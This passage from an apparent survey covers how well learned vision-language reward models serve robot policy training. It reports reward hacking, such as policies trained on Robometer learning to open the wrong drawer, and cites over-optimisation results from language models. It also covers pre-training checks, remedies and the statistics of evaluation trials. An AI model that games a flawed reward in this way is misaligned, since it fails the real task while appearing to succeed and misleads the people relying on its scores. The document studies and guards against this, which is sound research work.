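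*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* also found that a judge can be too strict. Its method asks the judge five times and gives a reward only if at least four answers are "success". If the answers are independent, this reduces a 30% chance of accepting a failure to 3%, while an 80% chance of accepting a success falls only to 74%. But more elaborate prompts with robot-specific criteria worked worse than a short one, because they rejected too many real successes. Similarly, for language models, *TinyV* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a policy improves less with each training step when the judge rejects correct answers.

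The evidence that false positives harm training is stronger than the evidence that false negatives do, but the best threshold depends on how often the policy succeeds and how easily it can try again. A policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts may need the reward to recognise nearly every success, while one that can make thousands of simulated attempts can still learn if the reward misses many. To choose a threshold, users therefore need benchmarks that report false-positive and false-negative rates separately rather than a single accuracy figure.

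Even when false positive and false negative rates are reported separately, they can change as the policy learns. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that as a policy improves, its remaining failures can become harder to detect, even when the judge plays no part in its training. It recommends reporting both the share of failures that the judge misses and how many there are. For example, a judge that misses 10% of 500 failures accepts 50 of them. If the policy improves until only 200 attempts fail, but the judge misses 20% of those, it accepts 40, so the number of false rewards falls even though the judge's miss rate doubles.

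## Training against a frozen reward: when the policy leaves the tested behaviour

A policy trained on a reward model's scores can drift towards behaviour that the model wrongly rewards. This behaviour may be too rare in the test recordings to affect the offline score, but each round of training makes it more common, so the next round rewards it more often. A frozen reward model stays fixed throughout training, so nothing corrects the mistake. Its accuracy on the recordings also stays the same, even though the policy no longer behaves as it did in them.

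### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* measured this process with two frozen robot rewards. In its main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The simulator determines the outcome from the drawers' positions, which the reward model doesn't receive.

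The main reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight camera frames. The team used PPO to fine-tune a diffusion policy over 40 rounds of 126 attempts each, and tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The base policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Robometer's average score |
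|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 |
| Exact completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

Both outcomes rose in every Robometer run. After three more runs with each reward, Robometer still produced 8.3 points (±3.3) more wrong-object failures than the exact reward. Few robot studies repeat training this often, so this is unusually solid evidence. The team also ran some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The base policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on the exact reward and 24.2% for the Robometer policies.

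Robometer had a good offline score, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on the base policy's own attempts, and the policy's success rate did rise after training, as that score would lead one to expect. But the success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that opens the wrong drawer from one that opens nothing, and wrong-object failures also increased. If opening the wrong drawer is worse than an ordinary failure by more than about 94% of what a success is worth, the training did more harm than good.

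### Why both outcomes rose

On the base policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The other failures mostly made little progress and averaged about 0.18, which pulled the overall average down to 0.32. Training favours attempts that score above average, so successes and wrong-object failures both replaced the other failures, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

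*CriticHack* explains the effect with an idealised form of training that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy. The best solution multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that depends on its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. For simplicity, suppose every attempt gets its group's average score and β is 0.5, which roughly matches the total change in the drawer task.

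| Outcome | Base policy | Average score | Multiplier | Predicted after training | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% | 47.6% |

The overall ROC-AUC hid the problem because it averages over all failures. Robometer hardly separated successes from wrong-object failures (0.539) but separated them well from other failures (0.914). Weighted by the 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, the average is 0.85. If the two values stayed the same, the larger share of wrong-object failures after training would lower the overall ROC-AUC to about 0.79. In Wu and colleagues' ManiSkill3 experiment, ROC-AUC instead rose after training, so it can rise or fall.

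Robometer's scores apparently depend on the action but not on which drawer the instruction names. When the team changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the others. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell below 0.02. RoboReward 8B also scored opening the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

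### When success falls

The team also trained from a second base policy, whose wrong-object failures Robometer scored higher than its successes (0.70 versus 0.63). One training method fine-tuned the policy's weights with PPO, as before. The other froze the weights and trained a small selector to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences for each attempt.

| Training on Robometer, five runs each | Success, before and after | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
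|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | 23% → 31% | 17% → 20% |
| Frozen weights, selected noise | 19% → 7% | 18% → 83% |

With selected noise, Robometer's average score rose from 0.35 to 0.78, while true success fell by about two-thirds. Selectors trained on the exact reward succeeded in 77% of attempts, so the task was not too hard for this method.

Research on language models had already established this pattern. Gao and colleagues (2022) studied it as over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while a more trusted measure of quality declines. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple case with school mathematics problems. A language model writes N answers, and a reward model picks one. As N grows, accuracy improves and then declines, while the reward of the chosen answer continues to rise.

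The selector result also shows that training can change a policy's behaviour quickly even when its weights are frozen. With only 24 options, the selector can quickly put most of its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, even if that sequence opens the wrong drawer. DSRL, the method behind most of the real-robot results so far, also selects noise for a frozen policy, but it chooses anew for each action and has far more options. DSRL worked well with RoboReward 8B in Lee and colleagues' test and badly with the unadapted Robometer on Stack Cups.

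### What a low error or a high correlation guarantees

Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy, or with some other good policy chosen for comparison. As *CriticHack* notes, citing Fluri and colleagues (2025), a low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for picking among a language model's answers. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on the base policy's answers. Let C measure how rarely the base policy does what the comparison policy does. If the comparison policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Then for any method of picking answers, there are cases in which

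regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the regret can be at least 0.25, which is a quarter of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. A small average error therefore does not rule out large regret when good behaviour is rare in the data.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation instead. Suppose that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of r on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They derive a lower limit on how much the true reward changes when the policy changes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case:

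gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in learned reward over the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the old:

χ² = Σ (new frequency)² / (old frequency) − 1

The distance between the new policy and the old one is 0 if nothing changes, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did. The first term of the bound is the part of the learned reward's gain that carries over to the true reward. The second term is the most that errors in the learned reward can subtract from that gain, and it grows with the distance.

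The earlier example with behaviours A, B and C shows how much the distance matters. Its first reward model had a correlation of about 0.95 with the truth but gave the top score to the worthless behaviour C, which occurred in 1 of the 100 recordings. If the policy switches entirely to B, which occurred in 49 recordings, χ² is 1.04. The bound guarantees that the average true score rises from 0.49 to at least 0.75, and it actually rises to 0.80. If the policy switches entirely to C, χ² is 99. The bound allows the true score to fall to 0, and it does. The correlation would have to be above 0.986 to rule out a loss at that distance with the same gain in learned reward.

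If the trained policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the correlation provides no guarantee. The theory is therefore most informative for fine-tuning a policy that already succeeds sometimes, and least so for training one from scratch.

The bound also suggests how to train. Instead of maximising the learned reward alone, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

learned reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

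where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Language-model training usually has a penalty too, but on changes in the policy's actions. For a robot that acts hundreds of times per attempt, small changes in each action can add up to very different situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the states and actions that the policy visits. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower limit on the true reward in general.

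They tested both kinds of penalty with flawed rewards in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the learned policy raised average speed by blocking motorway on-ramps. For the chatbot, they followed Gao and colleagues in treating a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the flawed reward. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions |
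|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty made every policy worse than the base policy, although all five rewards correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. With the χ² penalty at its best strength, every policy improved, but finding that strength required the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. None of the flawed rewards was a vision-language model.

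### How hard each use pushes

*CriticHack* ranked 20,992 attempts at the drawer task by Robometer's score to measure what happens as selection gets stricter. The attempts came from 41 versions of the second base policy at different stages of training. Robometer's ROC-AUC across all the attempts was 0.81.

| Attempts kept | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,992 | 30% | 17% | 52% |
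| Top 256 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Top 64 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Top 16 | 19% | 81% | 0% |

Keeping the top 256 is about as selective as picking the best of 80 attempts, and keeping the top 16 is like picking the best of 1,300. Mild selection removes ordinary failures and raises the share of successes, but stricter selection favours the failures that Robometer mistakenly scores highest. The drop to 19% is based on only three successes in 16 attempts, so it may be chance, but wrong-object failures clearly dominate among the highest-scoring attempts.

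Filtering recordings usually puts the least pressure on a reward, because it keeps a large share of a fixed collection. Picking the best of N attempts also puts little pressure on the reward when N is small. *RewardBench 2* gives the clearest evidence that offline scores predict better under light pressure. Its scores predicted best-of-16 results well but hardly separated most of the policies trained with PPO. On robots, *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) fine-tuned a model to compare states, which improved its offline accuracy. Using the model to select among several predicted futures raised average success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation.

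The choice of metric also matters for selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model by how often it misorders two of the base policy's answers, and the result by how often the chosen answer beats a typical one. By these standards, picking the best of N answers is as good as any method if N is well chosen. This favours pairwise accuracy over MAE for testing reward models used for selection. But even a reward model that misorders few pairs can pick bad answers when N is very large.

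Selection can also go wrong at small N if the reward model doesn't suit the task. In their survey, Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately awkward instructions, in which using a mismatched model to choose actions cut a π0 policy's simulated success to under a fifth. They also warn that a weak selector can go unnoticed when the candidates are strong, because there are few bad ones to pick.

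Fine-tuning moves the policy further from the tested behaviour because its next attempts depend on the scores of its last ones. Training from scratch moves it furthest, since the policy has to behave in ways that no recording contains as it learns. Policies trained from scratch exploited the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini, but not the Google DeepMind team's CLIP rewards, at least within that team's training budget. Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including their own, sometimes gave moderate scores just because an object was close to its goal or lined up with it.

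Offline scores probably predict results better under low optimization pressure, but the robot evidence for this is indirect. A proper test would use each of several reward models for filtering, selection and training on the same task, then compare how well one offline score predicts the results of each use.

### Checking the reward before and during training

The most direct precaution is to test the reward model on the policy's own attempts, which *CriticHack* proposes doing before training. A person or simulator sorts the base policy's attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and the reward model scores them. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

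The team tested the check on a second task, in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. The base policy picked a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. When the wrong cube was there, the check predicted that training would cause problems, and training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, the check predicted no problems, and training eliminated wrong-object stacks. The reward model and the base policy were the same in both cases, so no single accuracy score for Robometer could have predicted both results.

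The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training. But the check depends on knowing which attempts the failures will replace. In the drawer task, the team compared wrong-object failures with all attempts. In the stacking task, they compared them with successes, because the robot stacks either one cube or the other. The drawer task's rule would have wrongly predicted trouble for the swapped cubes, where wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Someone also has to think of the failure type in advance, and the base policy has to produce it often enough to measure.

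Repeating the accuracy check on fresh attempts during training can reveal failures that the base policy never produced, but whoever labels the attempts still has to separate types of failure. Robometer's ROC-AUC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.365 on the second base policy's attempts and 0.401 on attempts by the policies trained with Robometer as the reward. Robometer had not become worse at telling the two apart, so the useful warning was the growing number of wrong-object failures.

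Stopping early helps when true success rises and then falls, provided someone measures it often enough to find the peak. It wouldn't have solved the drawer problem, because with fine-tuned weights, wrong-object failures had already increased at the first checkpoint and kept increasing with distance from the base policy. Stopping halfway would have kept only 37% of the gain in success but 53% of the increase in wrong-object failures. Keeping the policy close to its start has the same drawback if a bad behaviour is already common and scores above average.

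Updating the reward addresses the mistake itself. *CriticHack* trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts. Most of the attempts came from policies used earlier in development, some of which had been trained against learned rewards. The table compares the classifier with Robometer on the second base policy, again in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
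|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Classifier alone | +15.8 | −1.2 |

Adding Robometer to the classifier gave no benefit here. For a single task, a few hundred labels from the right policies may be more useful than a general reward model with a good benchmark score, although the classifier would not work for another task. Some methods, such as PROGRESSOR, refine the reward throughout training, so an offline score from before training no longer describes the reward the policy receives.

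The team's other remedy needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the camera frames again and passes them to Robometer. The new images therefore don't show whether the policy opened the wrong drawer. With this method, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the exact reward. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts because successful attempts usually nudged another drawer too. Re-rendering requires a simulator that tracks the position of every object, and in such a simulator, a programmer can often write an exact test of success instead.

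## Policy training as the final test: its cost and its noise

Researchers have to train a policy with a reward to measure how often that policy succeeds. They have the resources to test only a few rewards at a time this way, and the results are often too noisy to rank the rewards.

### What one training run costs

In simulation, much of the computation goes into the reward. Each of Wu and colleagues' PPO runs in ManiSkill3 took about 768,000 steps. They queried the reward model every ten steps and reused each score in between, which made 76,800 queries per run. A progress query took 0.36 seconds, so one run would need nearly 8 hours of queries if they were made one at a time. The frame-comparison model writes out its reasoning first and takes about 7 seconds per query, or more than six days per run. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Scoring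 all 22 models on RoboRewardBench takes 62,282 queries, fewer than one of these runs, although each of those queries covers a whole video.

Querying the reward model less often saves computation but can change the result. With the frame-comparison reward, policy success was 57.1% with a query every 5 steps and 52.6% with one every 16, perhaps because the most recent score was often for a state the robot had already left.

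Training on a real robot is limited mainly by robot time and the time of the person supervising it. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues completed 10,000 steps in at most 45 minutes and needed a person only to reset the scene. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran the same number of steps at 15 per second, which is about 11 minutes of movement, so resets, computation and policy updates probably take up most of a run. Each run by Lee and colleagues took at least 106 attempts, including 20 to warm up, before any evaluation.

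Even at 45 minutes per run, policy training time adds up over a whole study. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared about 40 adapted versions of Robometer offline. Training a policy on every version for all three tasks would have taken about 120 runs, or 90 hours at Liang and colleagues' pace. Thiruvenkadam's team called this impractical and trained policies on five versions.

The evaluation included 20 trials per task for the base policy and each of the five trained policies, 360 trials in all. If these had the same time limits as the training attempts, evaluation could have added up to 156,000 steps, slightly more than the 150,000 steps of online training.

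### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a trained policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 30% to 70%.

If a policy trained on another reward succeeds 15 times out of 20, its interval runs from 53% to 89%. The two intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the policies differ. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of 0.19, so the 25-point gap could easily be due to chance. The second policy would need 17 successes to bring the p-value below 0.05.

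The next table shows how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |

Halving the difference between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes 356 trials per policy. For results on a single task, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Robot studies with 20 trials per policy can therefore identify a reward that ruins a policy, but they can't rank rewards that produce policies with similar success rates.

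Better test procedures reduce the number of trials needed. A sequential test checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the chance of a false conclusion. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its sequential test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests. The test also distinguished policies faster when trials were scored by graded progress instead of success or failure, though in a study of rewards the progress scores must not come from the reward model being tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones and saves up to a quarter of the real trials, but only when the real and simulated results agree closely.

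### Training twice on the same reward

More test trials measure one trained policy more precisely, but they don't capture the variation between training runs. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Thiruvenkadam and colleagues repeated their training runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) computes Wilson intervals from ten complete training runs per method, so its intervals include that variation.

The five runs on a cable task in *Robotic Data Inoculation* give a rough idea of the size of this variation. Each run had between 4 and 11 successes in 20 trials, and the standard deviation of their success rates is 13.5 percentage points. Chance in the trials would account for about 11 points, which leaves roughly 8 points for differences between training runs (variances add, so 8² + 11² is about 13.5²). Five runs are too few to estimate the 8-point figure precisely, but it would be a mistake to assume that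 it is zero.

Such noise also weakens any correlation between offline scores and policy success. If S is the true standard deviation of success across rewards and E is the standard deviation of the noise, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(S² / (S² + E²))

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8, S is 15 points, and training runs vary by 8 points.

| Training runs per reward | Trials per run | Expected correlation |
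|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.71 |

Three runs with 20 trials each do slightly better than one run with 400 trials. If training takes 45 minutes and a trial takes one minute, the three runs also need about half as much robot time. A study with one run and 20 trials per reward, like Thiruvenkadam and colleagues', could thus make a strong relation look moderate. The narrow range of rewards lowers the correlation further.

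### What else the result reflects

A policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' robot test, policies trained with a person's success labels succeeded in only 75% and 90% of trials. Those labels were the best reward the team could provide, so the remaining failures came from the base policy, the algorithm, the length of training or bad luck.

In ManiSkill3, the simulator's own reward raised success only from 55.6% to 60.7%. A learned reward that achieved half of this gain would look like a weak reward. Distinguishing the two would take about 6,000 trials per policy, but Wu and colleagues ran 1,600.

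Exploration also limits the result of policy training. A policy that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 42% chance of failing 86 attempts in a row. If it does, even a perfect success detector would give no reward.

The scale of the reward can matter as much as its accuracy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues combined Robometer's progress scores with a human reward of −1 for every step before success. Suppose that training adds the two at each step, and the arm hovers where Robometer's progress score is 0.8. If the progress score has a weight of 1, the robot receives −0.2 per step while hovering, so it does better by finishing. With a weight of 2, it receives 0.6 per step while hovering, and finishing stops that reward. The reward model's offline score is the same in both cases. Wu and colleagues also multiply each type of reward by its own scaling factor, so a fair comparison of rewards requires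 tuning the scale equally well for each.

A poor policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward was poor. Two extra training runs make the result easier to interpret. One uses a trusted reward, such as human labels or the simulator's built-in reward, and shows how much improvement the setup allows. The other uses a constant reward and shows what the algorithm does without information about the task.

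### Filtered imitation as a cheaper test

Filtered imitation removes several of these complications. The policy learns from fixed recordings without exploring, and every reward model scores the same behaviour. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare seven reward models. The paper's own system, also called ARS, has one agent propose a timeline of events in a video and a second agent check it before estimating progress.

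All seven models scored 4,096 recorded attempts at ten long simulated tasks. The team cut the attempts into ten-action pieces, kept those in which a model's progress score rose, and trained policies to imitate them. They did three training runs per reward and ran 1,000 trials for each of 15 checkpoints. The table includes each model's VOC from a separate test on expert recordings in another simulator.

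| Reward model | VOC | Actions kept | Success, best checkpoint | Success, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all recordings) | – | 100% | 44.2% | 40.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 0.828 | 13.7% | 38.6% | 36.8% |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 13.6% | 41.5% | 34.1% |
| TOPReward, 8B | 0.930 | 77.0% | 43.1% | 37.9% |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 52.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 89.5% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
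| TOPReward, 32B | 0.945 | 67.9% | 47.6% | 40.5% |
| ARS | 0.995 | 66.9% | 57.9% | 51.6% |

VOC has a correlation of 0.82 with success at the best checkpoint and 0.68 at the final one. This is encouraging for an offline metric, because the seven models differ in design and the recordings came from a different simulator. But with only seven models, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from 0.17 to 0.97. VOC also suits this particular use, since the filter depends only on whether a score rises. A measure of how well each model avoided crediting work on the wrong object correlated at only 0.32 with success at the best checkpoint.

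Even this fairly large experiment doesn't rank all the rewards reliably. The 32B version of TOPReward scores higher than Robometer at the best checkpoint but lower at the final one, and Wu and colleagues' model and R²VLM also reverse order. Hu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same trials that they report, which inflates the best-checkpoint figures. The final-checkpoint figures are fairer, but they varied more between training runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9 points compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the best checkpoints.

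The results also differ from those of full training. In Wu and colleagues' PPO test, their progress model trained the best policy, followed by Robometer and then TOPReward. In this filtering test, Robometer ranks first of the three and Wu and colleagues' model last, with a policy that did worse than one trained to imitate all the recordings. The tasks and simulators differ, and each team's system won its own comparison, but the filter also explains part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' model gives progress in steps of 0.1, so its score didn't change over 77% of the pieces, and the filter discarded them. A different filter might have ranked the models differently.

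### Fixed data, simulators and short runs

Offline reinforcement learning also uses fixed recordings, but it can learn which parts of different attempts to combine. How well it tests a reward depends heavily on the recordings. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies to open a simulated drawer, using recordings of random movements, a half-trained policy and an expert. The paper's own method learns a reward from a vision-language model's comparisons of pairs of images.

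| Reward | Random data | Half-trained data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Constant reward | 19% | 84% | 100% |
| CLIP similarity | 0% | 24% | 99% |
| Learned from model comparisons | 91% | 85% | 99% |
| Learned from true comparisons, 25% flipped | 99% | 52% | 99% |
| Learned from true comparisons, 50% flipped | 51% | 16% | 99% |

On expert data, every reward works because the policy only needs to copy the data. A reward learned from comparisons with half the answers flipped contains no information about the task, yet the policy trained on it opens the drawer 99% of the time. On the random data, policies trained with CLIP similarity and with the learned reward differ by 91 points. On the half-trained data, even a reward learned from comparisons that are 75% correct produces a worse policy than a constant reward, perhaps because it gives some movements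 higher values for no good reason.

A good result from offline reinforcement learning therefore means little unless a constant reward does clearly worse on the same recordings. Even then, it can't show whether a policy would find and exploit reward errors outside the recordings. Liang and colleagues' results offer limited support for using offline training in place of online training. Robometer beat RoboReward in both kinds of reinforcement learning on real robots, but this was only one pair of rewards, and the offline and online tasks differed.

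Simulation allows repeated runs and thousands of trials, but reward models may score rendered images differently from real ones. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned progress model outperformed plain Qwen3-VL in simulated PPO, and in real-robot imitation it produced the better policy on three of four tasks. The two results agree modestly, but they don't isolate the effect of simulation because the learning method also changed.

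Short training runs can reveal a reward that harms the policy right away. They are less suited to ranking good rewards, because the reward that speeds up early learning may not lead to the best final policy. A short run may also end before the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward. Teams that already save checkpoints could evaluate them, without more training, to measure how well the ranking after a tenth or a quarter of training matches the final ranking.

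### Designing a validation study

None of the four studies with the most useful data combines several reward models, repeated training and offline scores from the policy being trained.

| Study | Rewards compared | Training runs per reward | Recordings used for the offline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, simulation | Several checkpoints of one model, number not stated | Not stated | Held-out episodes of the same tasks |
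| Thiruvenkadam and colleagues | 5 versions of one model | 1 per task | Attempts by two other policies |
| Wu and colleagues, simulation | Their own models, plain Qwen3-VL and three outside models | 1 | The policy's own attempts, for their own models only |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 7 | 3 | Expert recordings in another simulator |

A sound study would choose its reward models before seeing their offline scores. It would include clearly bad rewards and several good ones from different families, and report results with and without the bad ones. It would use each reward to train the same base policy with the same algorithm and number of steps, and would also include runs with a trusted reward and a constant reward.

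The offline test should score every reward model on the same fresh attempts by the base policy. Repeating the test on attempts from the middle and end of training would show whether the original scores still hold as the policy changes. The trained policies should then start from matched positions, and people who don't know which reward trained each policy should judge whether it succeeded and record the type of any failure.

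The main result would be the correlation between offline score and policy success within each task, averaged over tasks. With eight rewards on one task, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.92. With eight rewards on each of six tasks, the interval for the average narrows to 0.32 to 0.78. It would be somewhat wider if the same eight reward models appear on every task. To test whether an offline score predicts the size of a gain, the team could fit the relation on five tasks, forecast policy success on the sixth, and report the forecast error.

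Three training runs for each of the 48 combinations would make 144 runs, or 108 hours at 45 minutes each. Twenty one-minute trials per run would add 48 hours. The total is about four working weeks on one robot, plus the time to label the offline recordings. That is a lot of work for one paper but feasible for several labs sharing it. Researchers could run the full design in simulation first, then use the robot to repeat a few combinations where two offline metrics rank the rewards differently.
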